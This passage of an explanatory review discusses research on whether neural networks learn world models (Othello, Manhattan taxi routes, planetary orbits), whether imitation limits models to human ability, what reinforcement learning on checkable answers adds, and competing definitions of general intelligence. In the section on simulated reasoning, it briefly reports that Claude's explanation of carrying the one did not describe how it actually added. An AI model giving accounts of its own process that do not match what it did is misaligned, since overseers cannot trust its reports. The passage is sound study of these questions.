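| Random | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The 69% figure is worse than it may look. The training routes averaged about 40 symbols. If the test routes were of similar length, about two thirds of them would have met no detour, so a single detour must have ruined nearly every route it affected.

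The researchers also drew a street map from a network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map from the network trained on random routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional mistakes don't explain the impossible streets.

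But despite its inconsistent map, this network coped well with detours and gave valid directions in most unfamiliar situations. The networks trained on shortest routes failed almost as soon as they left the best path. The same study found a similar difference in Othello. A network trained on random games passed the tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, but one trained on championship games did neither. Expert games and shortest routes leave out most of the situations that follow a bad move, so a network may learn less about the underlying rules from them than from random examples.

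### Predicting orbits, then forces

Newton's law gives researchers an even clearer target than a street map. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were extremely accurate, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

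To find out whether it had learned more than the shapes of orbits, Vafa and colleagues examined its inductive bias. A few examples never fully determine the answers to new cases, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in the rest in one way rather than another. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms would do so using masses, positions and velocities. The inductive-bias probe tests for this as follows:

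1. The researchers specify the state. For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They invent a task by choosing a simple function of the state at random and calculating its value for 100 examples.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on these examples, which means that they continue its training on the new task.
4. They record the copy's answers for other orbits.
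5. They repeat this with 100 invented tasks and a fresh copy for each.
6. They compare the answers for pairs of orbits across all the copies. If the network extrapolates from the state, orbits in similar states should get similar answers, and orbits in different states should usually get different ones. A simple model that receives the true state, called the oracle, shows how similar the answers ought to be.

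The probe tests for a pattern across many tasks instead of marking individual answers right or wrong, because 100 examples allow several reasonable extrapolations. The orbit network did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, even for our solar system. They repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. When they trained the oracle on the same force data and ran the search on its predictions, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

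Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. All five samples were random draws from one fine-tuned network's predictions, so the formulas may differ because no short formula fits those predictions, rather than because the network switches between laws. In either case, the network had not learned to use Newton's law.

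Networks trained on Othello also scored low on the probe. They tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, perhaps because training to predict the next move does little to teach a network to tell such boards apart. But a network that scores low on the probe may still have learned a good deal about the board. When transformers had to learn which player had more discs, one already trained on Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, while one that started from random parameters reached 75.4%.

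### Newton's law with a shorter memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, traces the failure on orbits to choices in the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had recovered only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. The network couldn't compute a force that depends on distance because it couldn't measure distance.

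A bigger network might not have helped. In smaller experiments, using longer lists of numbers for each symbol improved the map little or made it worse, while using fewer, wider intervals improved it greatly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates directly. They also added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up as a network extended an orbit.

The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law determines a planet's next position from the last two:

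r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. For example, in a circular orbit with a radius of 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step. The formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

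Liu and colleagues report that a transformer with a long memory fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With a short memory, it instead developed internal representations of Newton's forces. If this holds up, the same kind of network trained on the same prediction task can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on the length of its memory.

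This is not quite a rediscovery of Newton's law. The researchers shortened the memory because they knew that the law needs only the last two positions. That assumption is common to much of physics, and the network still had to find how gravity weakens with distance. But every star in their simplified orbits has the same mass, so a network can't learn from them how force depends on the star's mass.

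The long-memory result may also explain why the original network did so well without forces. An ellipse accurately describes the motion of a single planet around a star. Training rewarded correct positions, and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict them.

### Larger models and other objections

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks were small by current standards, and each was trained on only one kind of data. Researchers use such networks because they can compare what the network learned with the known board, map or law. The results may not carry over to language models, which are trained on text that discusses gravity and street maps in many contexts.

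Tests of larger models have given mixed results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board and learned very similar features. In the taxi study, by contrast, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating of three people but was often inconsistent when the clues left several arrangements open. Given two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

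Vafa and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small version of the force task. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the size of the force for ten of them, but didn't say that the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and most of their answers were poor. The example printed in the paper can be solved by noticing that each number multiplied by the squared distance from the Sun is about 0.0212. The missing number for the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), should therefore be about 0.0000323. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they had difficulty recognising that it applied. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

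Some errors that seem to show a faulty world model may instead come from missing particular facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a test by Ullman in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone who had read the label would be wrong about the contents, but it often predicted the same when the bag was transparent. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag.

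Another objection is that a probe of internal activity may find information that the network doesn't use. This objection is weaker for Othello-GPT, because edits to its internal activity changed the moves it predicted. It is stronger for the taxi networks, because they treated routes to the same place differently even though probes could read the current intersection. Fine-tuning has a different weakness, because it alters the network under study. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this criticism in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics".

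People's mental maps are inconsistent too. Many assume that Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. Someone with a distorted idea of Manhattan can usually still get around a closed street. So an impossible map doesn't by itself show that a system lacks the kind of knowledge people have. The taxi study didn't give drivers the same tests, and drivers can read street signs, which the networks could not. The networks' collapse in performance after one detour is better evidence of a real deficiency than the strange map is.

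### What a convincing positive result would look like

The best test would use situations in which the law gives different answers from the rules a network is likely to have learned instead. For orbits, researchers could train a network on orbits around stars within a limited range of masses, then test it on orbits around heavier stars or on a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through an orbit. A network that had only learned to continue ellipses would predict the wrong path once the engine fired.

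They could also edit the network as Li and colleagues did, but check whether the effect is as large as Newton's law predicts. Suppose they find where a network represents the mass of a star and double that value while a planet like the Earth is on a circular orbit. By Newton's law, the planet should swing inwards on an ellipse and return after about 141 days instead of 365. If the network's predictions followed that new path, and did so for many other masses and orbits, it would be hard to explain the results by a stored collection of familiar curves.

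The same representation should then help with other tasks. After seeing a few examples of forces, the network should predict the rest, and symbolic regression should return the same formula from every sample. Researchers would have to repeat the test with networks trained in several ways, without choosing the training setup to suit the law they hoped to find. Othello-GPT has come closest, because its predictions remained correct on edited boards that no game could produce. No network in these studies has passed all the tests for a physical law.

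## Whether imitation limits a system to the ability of those it imitates

The Othello and orbit networks learned from correct, computer-generated data. Language models learn mostly from people, who make mistakes and don't know everything. If training rewards a model for reproducing what people do, it seems the model should do no better than they do.

### The imitation objective

In imitation learning, a network receives the situations that demonstrators faced, and training adjusts it to give a high probability to what they did. Let s be a situation, a the demonstrator's action and p(a | s) the probability that the network gives to this action. Training minimises the average loss over N recorded actions:

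L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Next-token prediction has the same form. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Suppose three chess players reach the same position. Two find the good move and the third blunders. If the network gives the good move probability x and the blunder 1 − x, its average loss is

−(2/3) log x − (1/3) log(1 − x)

The loss is 0.69 at x = 1/2, falls to its minimum of 0.64 at x = 2/3, and rises to 0.84 at x = 0.9. It therefore increases if the network chooses the good move more often than the players did. In any situation, the loss is lowest when the network's probability for each action equals the share of demonstrators who took it.

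Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive a ceiling from this:

1. With unlimited data and a network that can represent anything, training produces the average of the demonstrators' distributions.
2. If each action earns some reward, the copy's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards.
3. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one demonstrator does as well as the copy.

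The proof assumes that the system picks actions with exactly the probabilities it learned. It also assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. If either assumption fails, the system may do better than every demonstrator.

### Sampling temperature

Whoever runs a trained model can change how it picks from its probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

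p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so 2/3 and 1/3 become 4/9 and 1/9, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.1, the good move is 1,024 times as likely as the blunder, and the copy plays it 99.9% of the time. Near zero, the copy almost always chooses whatever most demonstrators chose.

Voting doesn't help in every position:

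| What the three players do | Good move at T = 1 | At T = 0.5 | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two find it | 67% | 80% | Almost always |
| One finds it, two make the same mistake | 33% | 20% | Almost never |
| One finds it, two make different mistakes | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nobody finds it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The copy can outplay all three players only if they blunder in different positions. If each player goes wrong in a different third of the positions, each finds the good move two thirds of the time, while the copy at a low temperature almost always finds it. If the players share an error, a low temperature makes the copy repeat it more consistently.

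### Copying weak chess players

Zhang and colleagues tested this with ChessFormer, a transformer with 50 million parameters. They trained separate versions on human games from the website Lichess, including only players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The network received the games as plain text, with no board, rules or ratings. They then rated each version through 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths. If the network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

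At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% of the available points. At a temperature of 1, neither version exceeded the highest rating in its training data.

Much of the improvement came from a limited number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the network's chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits their explanation that a weak player may play reasonably until making a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

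The version trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training games were less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. On this account, a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated one in the same way.

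After about 15 moves, nearly every position is new, so for most of a game the copy cannot choose the move that most players made in the same position. It has to generalise from similar positions. Even so, it improves on the players only by removing their errors. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise.

### Combining what different people know

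A copy can also outperform all of its demonstrators if each contributes most to the subjects they know best. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor write all the training text, with the lawyer writing 90% of the text about law and the doctor writing 90% of the text about medicine. Each is always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both subjects, each would score 50%. A perfect copy of their combined writing would score 90%, even at a temperature of 1, because it mostly learned law from the lawyer and medicine from the doctor.

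Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They tested it by training small language models on thousands of invented facts, written by simulated experts who each knew only some of them. With enough experts, the models answered almost perfectly even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. When the experts instead made independent random errors, a model trained on 100 experts scored over 80%, although each expert knew only 20% of the facts. The right answer could be the most common one without a majority of experts giving it, because the wrong answers were spread over many possibilities.

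Models find it harder to answer a question that none of their experts could. One expert may know which country a person was born in, while another knows that country's capital. A model that combines these facts can name the capital of the person's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalisation". They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on single facts and 80,000 examples of combined facts that individual experts knew. On combinations that no expert knew, it scored 34%, against 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. When it wrote down the intermediate fact first, it scored over 60%.

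Combining known facts can produce an answer that is new to everyone, so imitation doesn't restrict a model to what any one person knows. But the training data in these experiments contained every component fact, along with examples of how to combine such facts. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Predicting text and writing it

In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a short essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer picks 101 and 103, multiplies them and types "10403, 101, 103". A predictor that has read only "10403" has to factor it. A computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits in a fraction of a second,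 but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a predictor would have to work out an experimental result that a scientist can copy from an instrument.

This is consistent with the proof of the ceiling, which compares a copy with demonstrators who face the same situation. The writer of the list is in a different situation from the predictor, because the writer knows the primes before typing their product. To match the writer's output from the text alone, a predictor would have to factor the product, which the writer may be unable to do. Achieving the best possible score on next-token prediction can therefore require more than human ability.

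However, setting a demanding objective doesn't guarantee that training will achieve it. A network trained to predict lottery numbers would not learn to do so. Yudkowsky himself accepted that language models would not factor large products. Training also puts little pressure on them to learn factoring. If one token in a million required it and the network gave the right token a probability of 1 in 1,000, its average loss would be only about 0.000007 higher than if it had predicted that token with certainty. Learning common words and familiar facts reduces the loss much more.

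Yudkowsky's argument removes a supposed limit on the ability of systems that imitate people, but it is little evidence of how capable any actual model is. Prediction can at least lead a model to calculate instead of copying, since Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers to predict the years of journal volumes.

### Copying people who solve problems

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two ways that imitation may be connected to optimisation, the search for whatever best achieves some goal. A system can solve a problem in order to predict what a person will do, in which case imitation arises from optimisation. It can also solve problems because it copies people who were solving them, and then the optimisation arises from imitation.

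A model that continues a grandmaster's written analysis of a chess game might look for the best move because a grandmaster will probably recommend it. Or it might compare candidate moves because such analyses usually contain comparisons. The output could be the same either way.

Christiano thought that the language models he was discussing optimised mostly by imitating human optimisation. As evidence, he said it was much easier to make them optimise this way than by constructing a text whose next words they could predict only by solving a hard problem. He considered most real cases a mixture of the two and expected stronger models to provide evidence on the question. Others in the same debate expected larger networks to rely less on imitating human optimisation, because the simplest way to predict people very accurately may be to reason about why they behave as they do.

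If Christiano is right, a model's methods depend more on the human record than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. The model's results could still be better than people's. For example, a model that has learned to check calculations can check one a hundred times, where a person might check it twice.

### Learning after training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that imitation can't replace continual learning. Someone who spends a year on an unfamiliar subject gains knowledge and habits of thought that no earlier record of their behaviour contained. A language model's parameters, by contrast, usually stay fixed once training ends.

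A network with fixed parameters would have to learn as it runs to imitate how a learner improves, and not only what the learner already knows. Suppose someone recorded every game AlphaZero played in training and taught a transformer to predict the moves from the record so far. To keep up with AlphaZero after the record ended, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of AlphaZero's further parameter updates without updating its own parameters. It would more likely keep playing at about the level of the last games it had seen.

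Byrnes also points to a difference in how people and language models use what others say. A model that has often seen people make a certain remark in a certain context tends to make it there, whereas a person who hears the remark may think it is nonsense and reply accordingly.

One reply to Byrnes is that language models do learn while they run, since they can pick up a new notation or task from examples in a prompt. This shows that a fixed network can do some learning, but not that such learning could replace a year's experience. Another reply is that developers can combine imitation with other kinds of training, but this is no objection to Byrnes's point about imitation alone. His argument is most relevant to work that depends on building up new knowledge over a long time, and less relevant to problems that a model can solve with the knowledge it already has.

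### Simulated reasoning

If a model learned to reason by copying how people write out their thoughts, a sceptic may say that it only simulates reasoning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reply that in this case the simulation is the real thing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity.
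2. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud. They write intermediate steps, use them to reach further steps, and sometimes notice and correct mistakes.
3. This process can solve problems and produce information that the model did not have at the start.
4. So it is a form of reasoning, whether or not the model understands the concepts involved.

Simulating an addition step by step gives the actual sum, and Kempt and Lavie treat reasoning as more like addition than like a storm, which can be simulated without making anything wet. They add that people also learn to reason by imitating others, and often use methods whose principles they don't understand.

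They concede that these models lack common sense and the grounding that people get from experience of the world, which makes the models' reasoning brittle. A wrong step early on can spoil everything that follows. They regard this reasoning as fundamentally different from human reasoning and claim only that it belongs to the same broad category.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that reasoning can be purely behavioural. Block's lookup machine would print the same steps without reasoning. The definition in step 1 excludes the machine because it has no intellectual capacity of its own, but this means the definition depends on the inner process as well as on behaviour. When researchers erased models' intermediate text before the answer, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by more than half, so the written steps seem to contribute to the result. But when Claude explained an addition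 by saying it had carried the one, its explanation did not describe how it had added. The test of whether a particular piece of written reasoning is more than an imitation is whether the answer depends on it.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers can also train a model without requiring it to match a demonstrator. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests.

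The Chinese company DeepSeek described a clear case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, and trained it to solve problems without first showing it worked solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, reasoning before it gave a final result.
2. A program gave each answer a reward r for being correct. It also rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from the result, but not for any particular way of reasoning.
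3. Each answer received a score, called its advantage, that compared its reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

4. Gradient descent made the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the objective limited how far the model could move at once.

If four of the 16 answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

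On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human participants. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers combined several answers to each question. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it more often reconsidered its steps or tried alternatives.

Imitating the demonstrators is no longer optimal under this objective. A solution that no person would write earns the full reward if the answer is right. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, which made its reasoning hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

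Unlike AlphaZero, which began with random parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a model already trained to imitate a huge amount of human text. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that another base model used reflective steps before reinforcement learning began, and that reinforcement learning made them more common. So we can't tell from the higher scores alone whether the training created new abilities or made the model use existing ones more reliably.

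### One attempt or many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

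1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, where the base models usually overtook the trained ones within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base model also already gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that a trained model wrote.

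With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 such problems in one test, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained a valid argument. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because the code had to pass every test.

They conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied made models find solutions more efficiently but did not give them new ways of reasoning. But training a small model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model did increase the number of problems it could solve when given many attempts.

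Pass@k has a weakness as a measure of ability, because someone still has to recognise the correct answer. A mathematician who gave 256 answers and couldn't tell which one was right would not usually get credit for solving the problem. Turning occasional success into reliable success is therefore a real improvement, even if it adds no new method. But Yue and colleagues' results indicate that training may also eliminate some of the rarer solutions. They left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

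### Getting beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning may fail on the problems where a model most needs a new method. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, the rewards then give the model no indication of what to change.

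Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got round this with partial credit. They invented puzzles in which a model has to program a factory that sorts robots by the coloured symbols on a tape, for example by accepting only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. They also devised the programming notation, so the base model could not have learned it from its training text. The base model, which has 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

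Rewarding the model only for complete solutions led to no progress. The researchers then rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed, which improved its programs but still produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

This is the best counterexample in these studies to the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. The base model's 12,800 failures make an average success rate above about 1 in 4,000 unlikely, though they don't prove that its chance of success was exactly zero. Nobody showed the model a solution, but people did supply the partial-credit rule. Sun and colleagues also cite an earlier method, ProRL, which they say extended models' abilities on puzzles that arrange letters in two dimensions,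 where the base model did poorly.

Cai and colleagues used demonstrations instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain came from combining imitation with reinforcement learning, and the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning could have achieved alone.

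Other results are closer to Yue and colleagues' account. *Select and Improve* (2026) first trained models on worked solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture of both. Reinforcement learning then taught the model trained on both to choose the better strategy for each kind of problem. Models that had learned only one strategy plateaued at about 50 to 60% accuracy because they had no alternative to choose.

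*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, always picking the most probable token, solved only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts. Short training mostly improved the format and structure of the model's answers, but longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

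These experiments suggest that short training with all-or-nothing rewards mainly selects among methods a model already has. Partial credit, demonstrations or longer training can take it beyond those methods. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and most of the tasks had known answers, so the results may not apply to the largest models of 2026, some of which have found new mathematical proofs.

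Sun and colleagues also tested how far newly learned skills carry over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained on simpler cases improved on harder ones and on cases that combined two skills they had practised separately. They still did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path forever.

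## General intelligence and performance on unfamiliar tasks

A model has learned something if it masters harder versions of a familiar task, even if it fails when a problem needs a different kind of solution. Whether that counts as general intelligence depends on the definition, and so does the conclusion of the sceptical argument. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Joseph Chen, 2026) compares six definitions using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought such definitions could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. A good one stays close to the ordinary use of the word, is exact and simple, and helps people find general laws. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple but far from the word's ordinary use.

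### Reward in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent may be a person or a program. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward from its environment. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

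An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
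- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

If a guessing game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30 (real descriptions would be longer), the guessing game has a weight of about one in a thousand and chess about one in a billion. An agent that earns a tenth of the possible reward in the guessing game then gets about 100,000 times as much credit as a perfect chess player gets for chess. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They also doubt that people would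 necessarily score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

This definition counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them. A heuristic gets credit wherever it works, and even a lookup table like Block's could score highly if it were large enough. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that imitating people heuristically is not general intelligence, because an imitator with enough range could also score highly. But we can't use the definition to settle whether any actual model qualifies, because it sets no pass mark and no program can compute K for every environment.

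The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports considering a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter note that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But ten extra bits would cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold, so the choice of language could decide which of two agents with different strengths ranks higher.

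### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how skilled it is. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill on tasks that require more generalisation, from less built-in knowledge and less experience. He controls for knowledge and experience because developers can otherwise produce almost any level of skill by writing the answers into a program or training it on enough examples.

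Take two invented learners that both know only the rules of a new board game:

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 100 | 100,000 |
| Games won afterwards against the same opponent | 80% | 80% |
| Games won on a larger board after 100 more practice games | 75% | 20% |

After the first round of practice, A and B are equally skilled at the game. On Chollet's definition, A is more intelligent because it needed only a thousandth as much experience as B. The last row shows why this difference may matter in practice. B's experience may have covered nearly every situation in the first test, so B had little need to generalise until the board changed.

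AlphaZero's strength at chess is a skill in this sense. Chollet would measure the intelligence of the training procedure that produced the player, and the millions of games it needed count against it. AlphaZero learned much faster than a person, but from far more experience, and of these two differences only the amount of experience matters for Chollet's definition.

Chollet limits the tasks to those that matter to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds because human tasks are, for now, the only range researchers can meaningfully assess. He offers his definition of intelligence as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

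*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Someone with decades of expertise may learn new subjects slowly and still seem highly intelligent. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Chollet's definition also leaves open whether an intelligent system must set its own goals or need only do whatever tasks people give it.

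### The argument that current models already qualify

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, starts from a common informal definition: a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, and Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describe it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

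1. General intelligence requires strong performance across many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, which no person has, or a mind that works like a human one.
2. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside each other's heads.
3. A fair comparison applies the same standard to machines.
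4. Current language models can hold conversations, reach gold-medal standard in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. This is stronger evidence than people demand of one another.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

The comment doesn't ask for revolutionary discoveries, because very few people make any.

The comment considers an objection close to the second half of the sceptical claim. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training text and must fail on truly new problems. The blog post *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial …”* takes up part of the answer, which is that every mind has to find structure in correlations. If that is right, learning from patterns in text doesn't disqualify a system from general intelligence, but it doesn't show that any particular system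 has extracted enough structure either. Othello-GPT and the orbit network both learned from correlations. Othello-GPT formed a representation of the board from lists of moves, while the orbit network predicted the motion of planets without learning the law of gravity.

The comment's definition of a world model is similarly undemanding. A system has one if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. By this standard, the taxi networks trained on the shortest routes had a poor model of Manhattan, because they could not handle a detour.

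The comment also rejects Chollet's central idea, on the grounds that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took one year, and that slower learning does not have to mean less intelligence. Chollet could agree that the two players are equally skilled, but by his definition the one who needed more practice would be less intelligent if both had started with the same knowledge. Someone who holds that definition can therefore accept everything in step 4 and still reject the conclusion.

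### Replies to the comment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the comment changes the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They say the term originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, but the comment treats high scores on known tests as enough. They add that developers increasingly train models on the tests or similar material, and that these models do worse when conditions change slightly.

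They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In an experiment on the reliability of news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The models therefore differed from people in behaviour as well as in process, which matters whenever someone has to know when not to trust an answer.

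However, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, and that definition doesn't support this second argument because it places no limits on how an agent works inside. It does support the complaint about narrow tests, since it covers every environment, not only those developers prepare for.

In the *Nature* article *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and language models as if both were black boxes. He argues that nobody can explain intelligent human behaviour without intelligence, but that engineers know language models work by statistical optimisation of next-token prediction. In his view, this mechanism explains what the models do without assuming they are intelligent.

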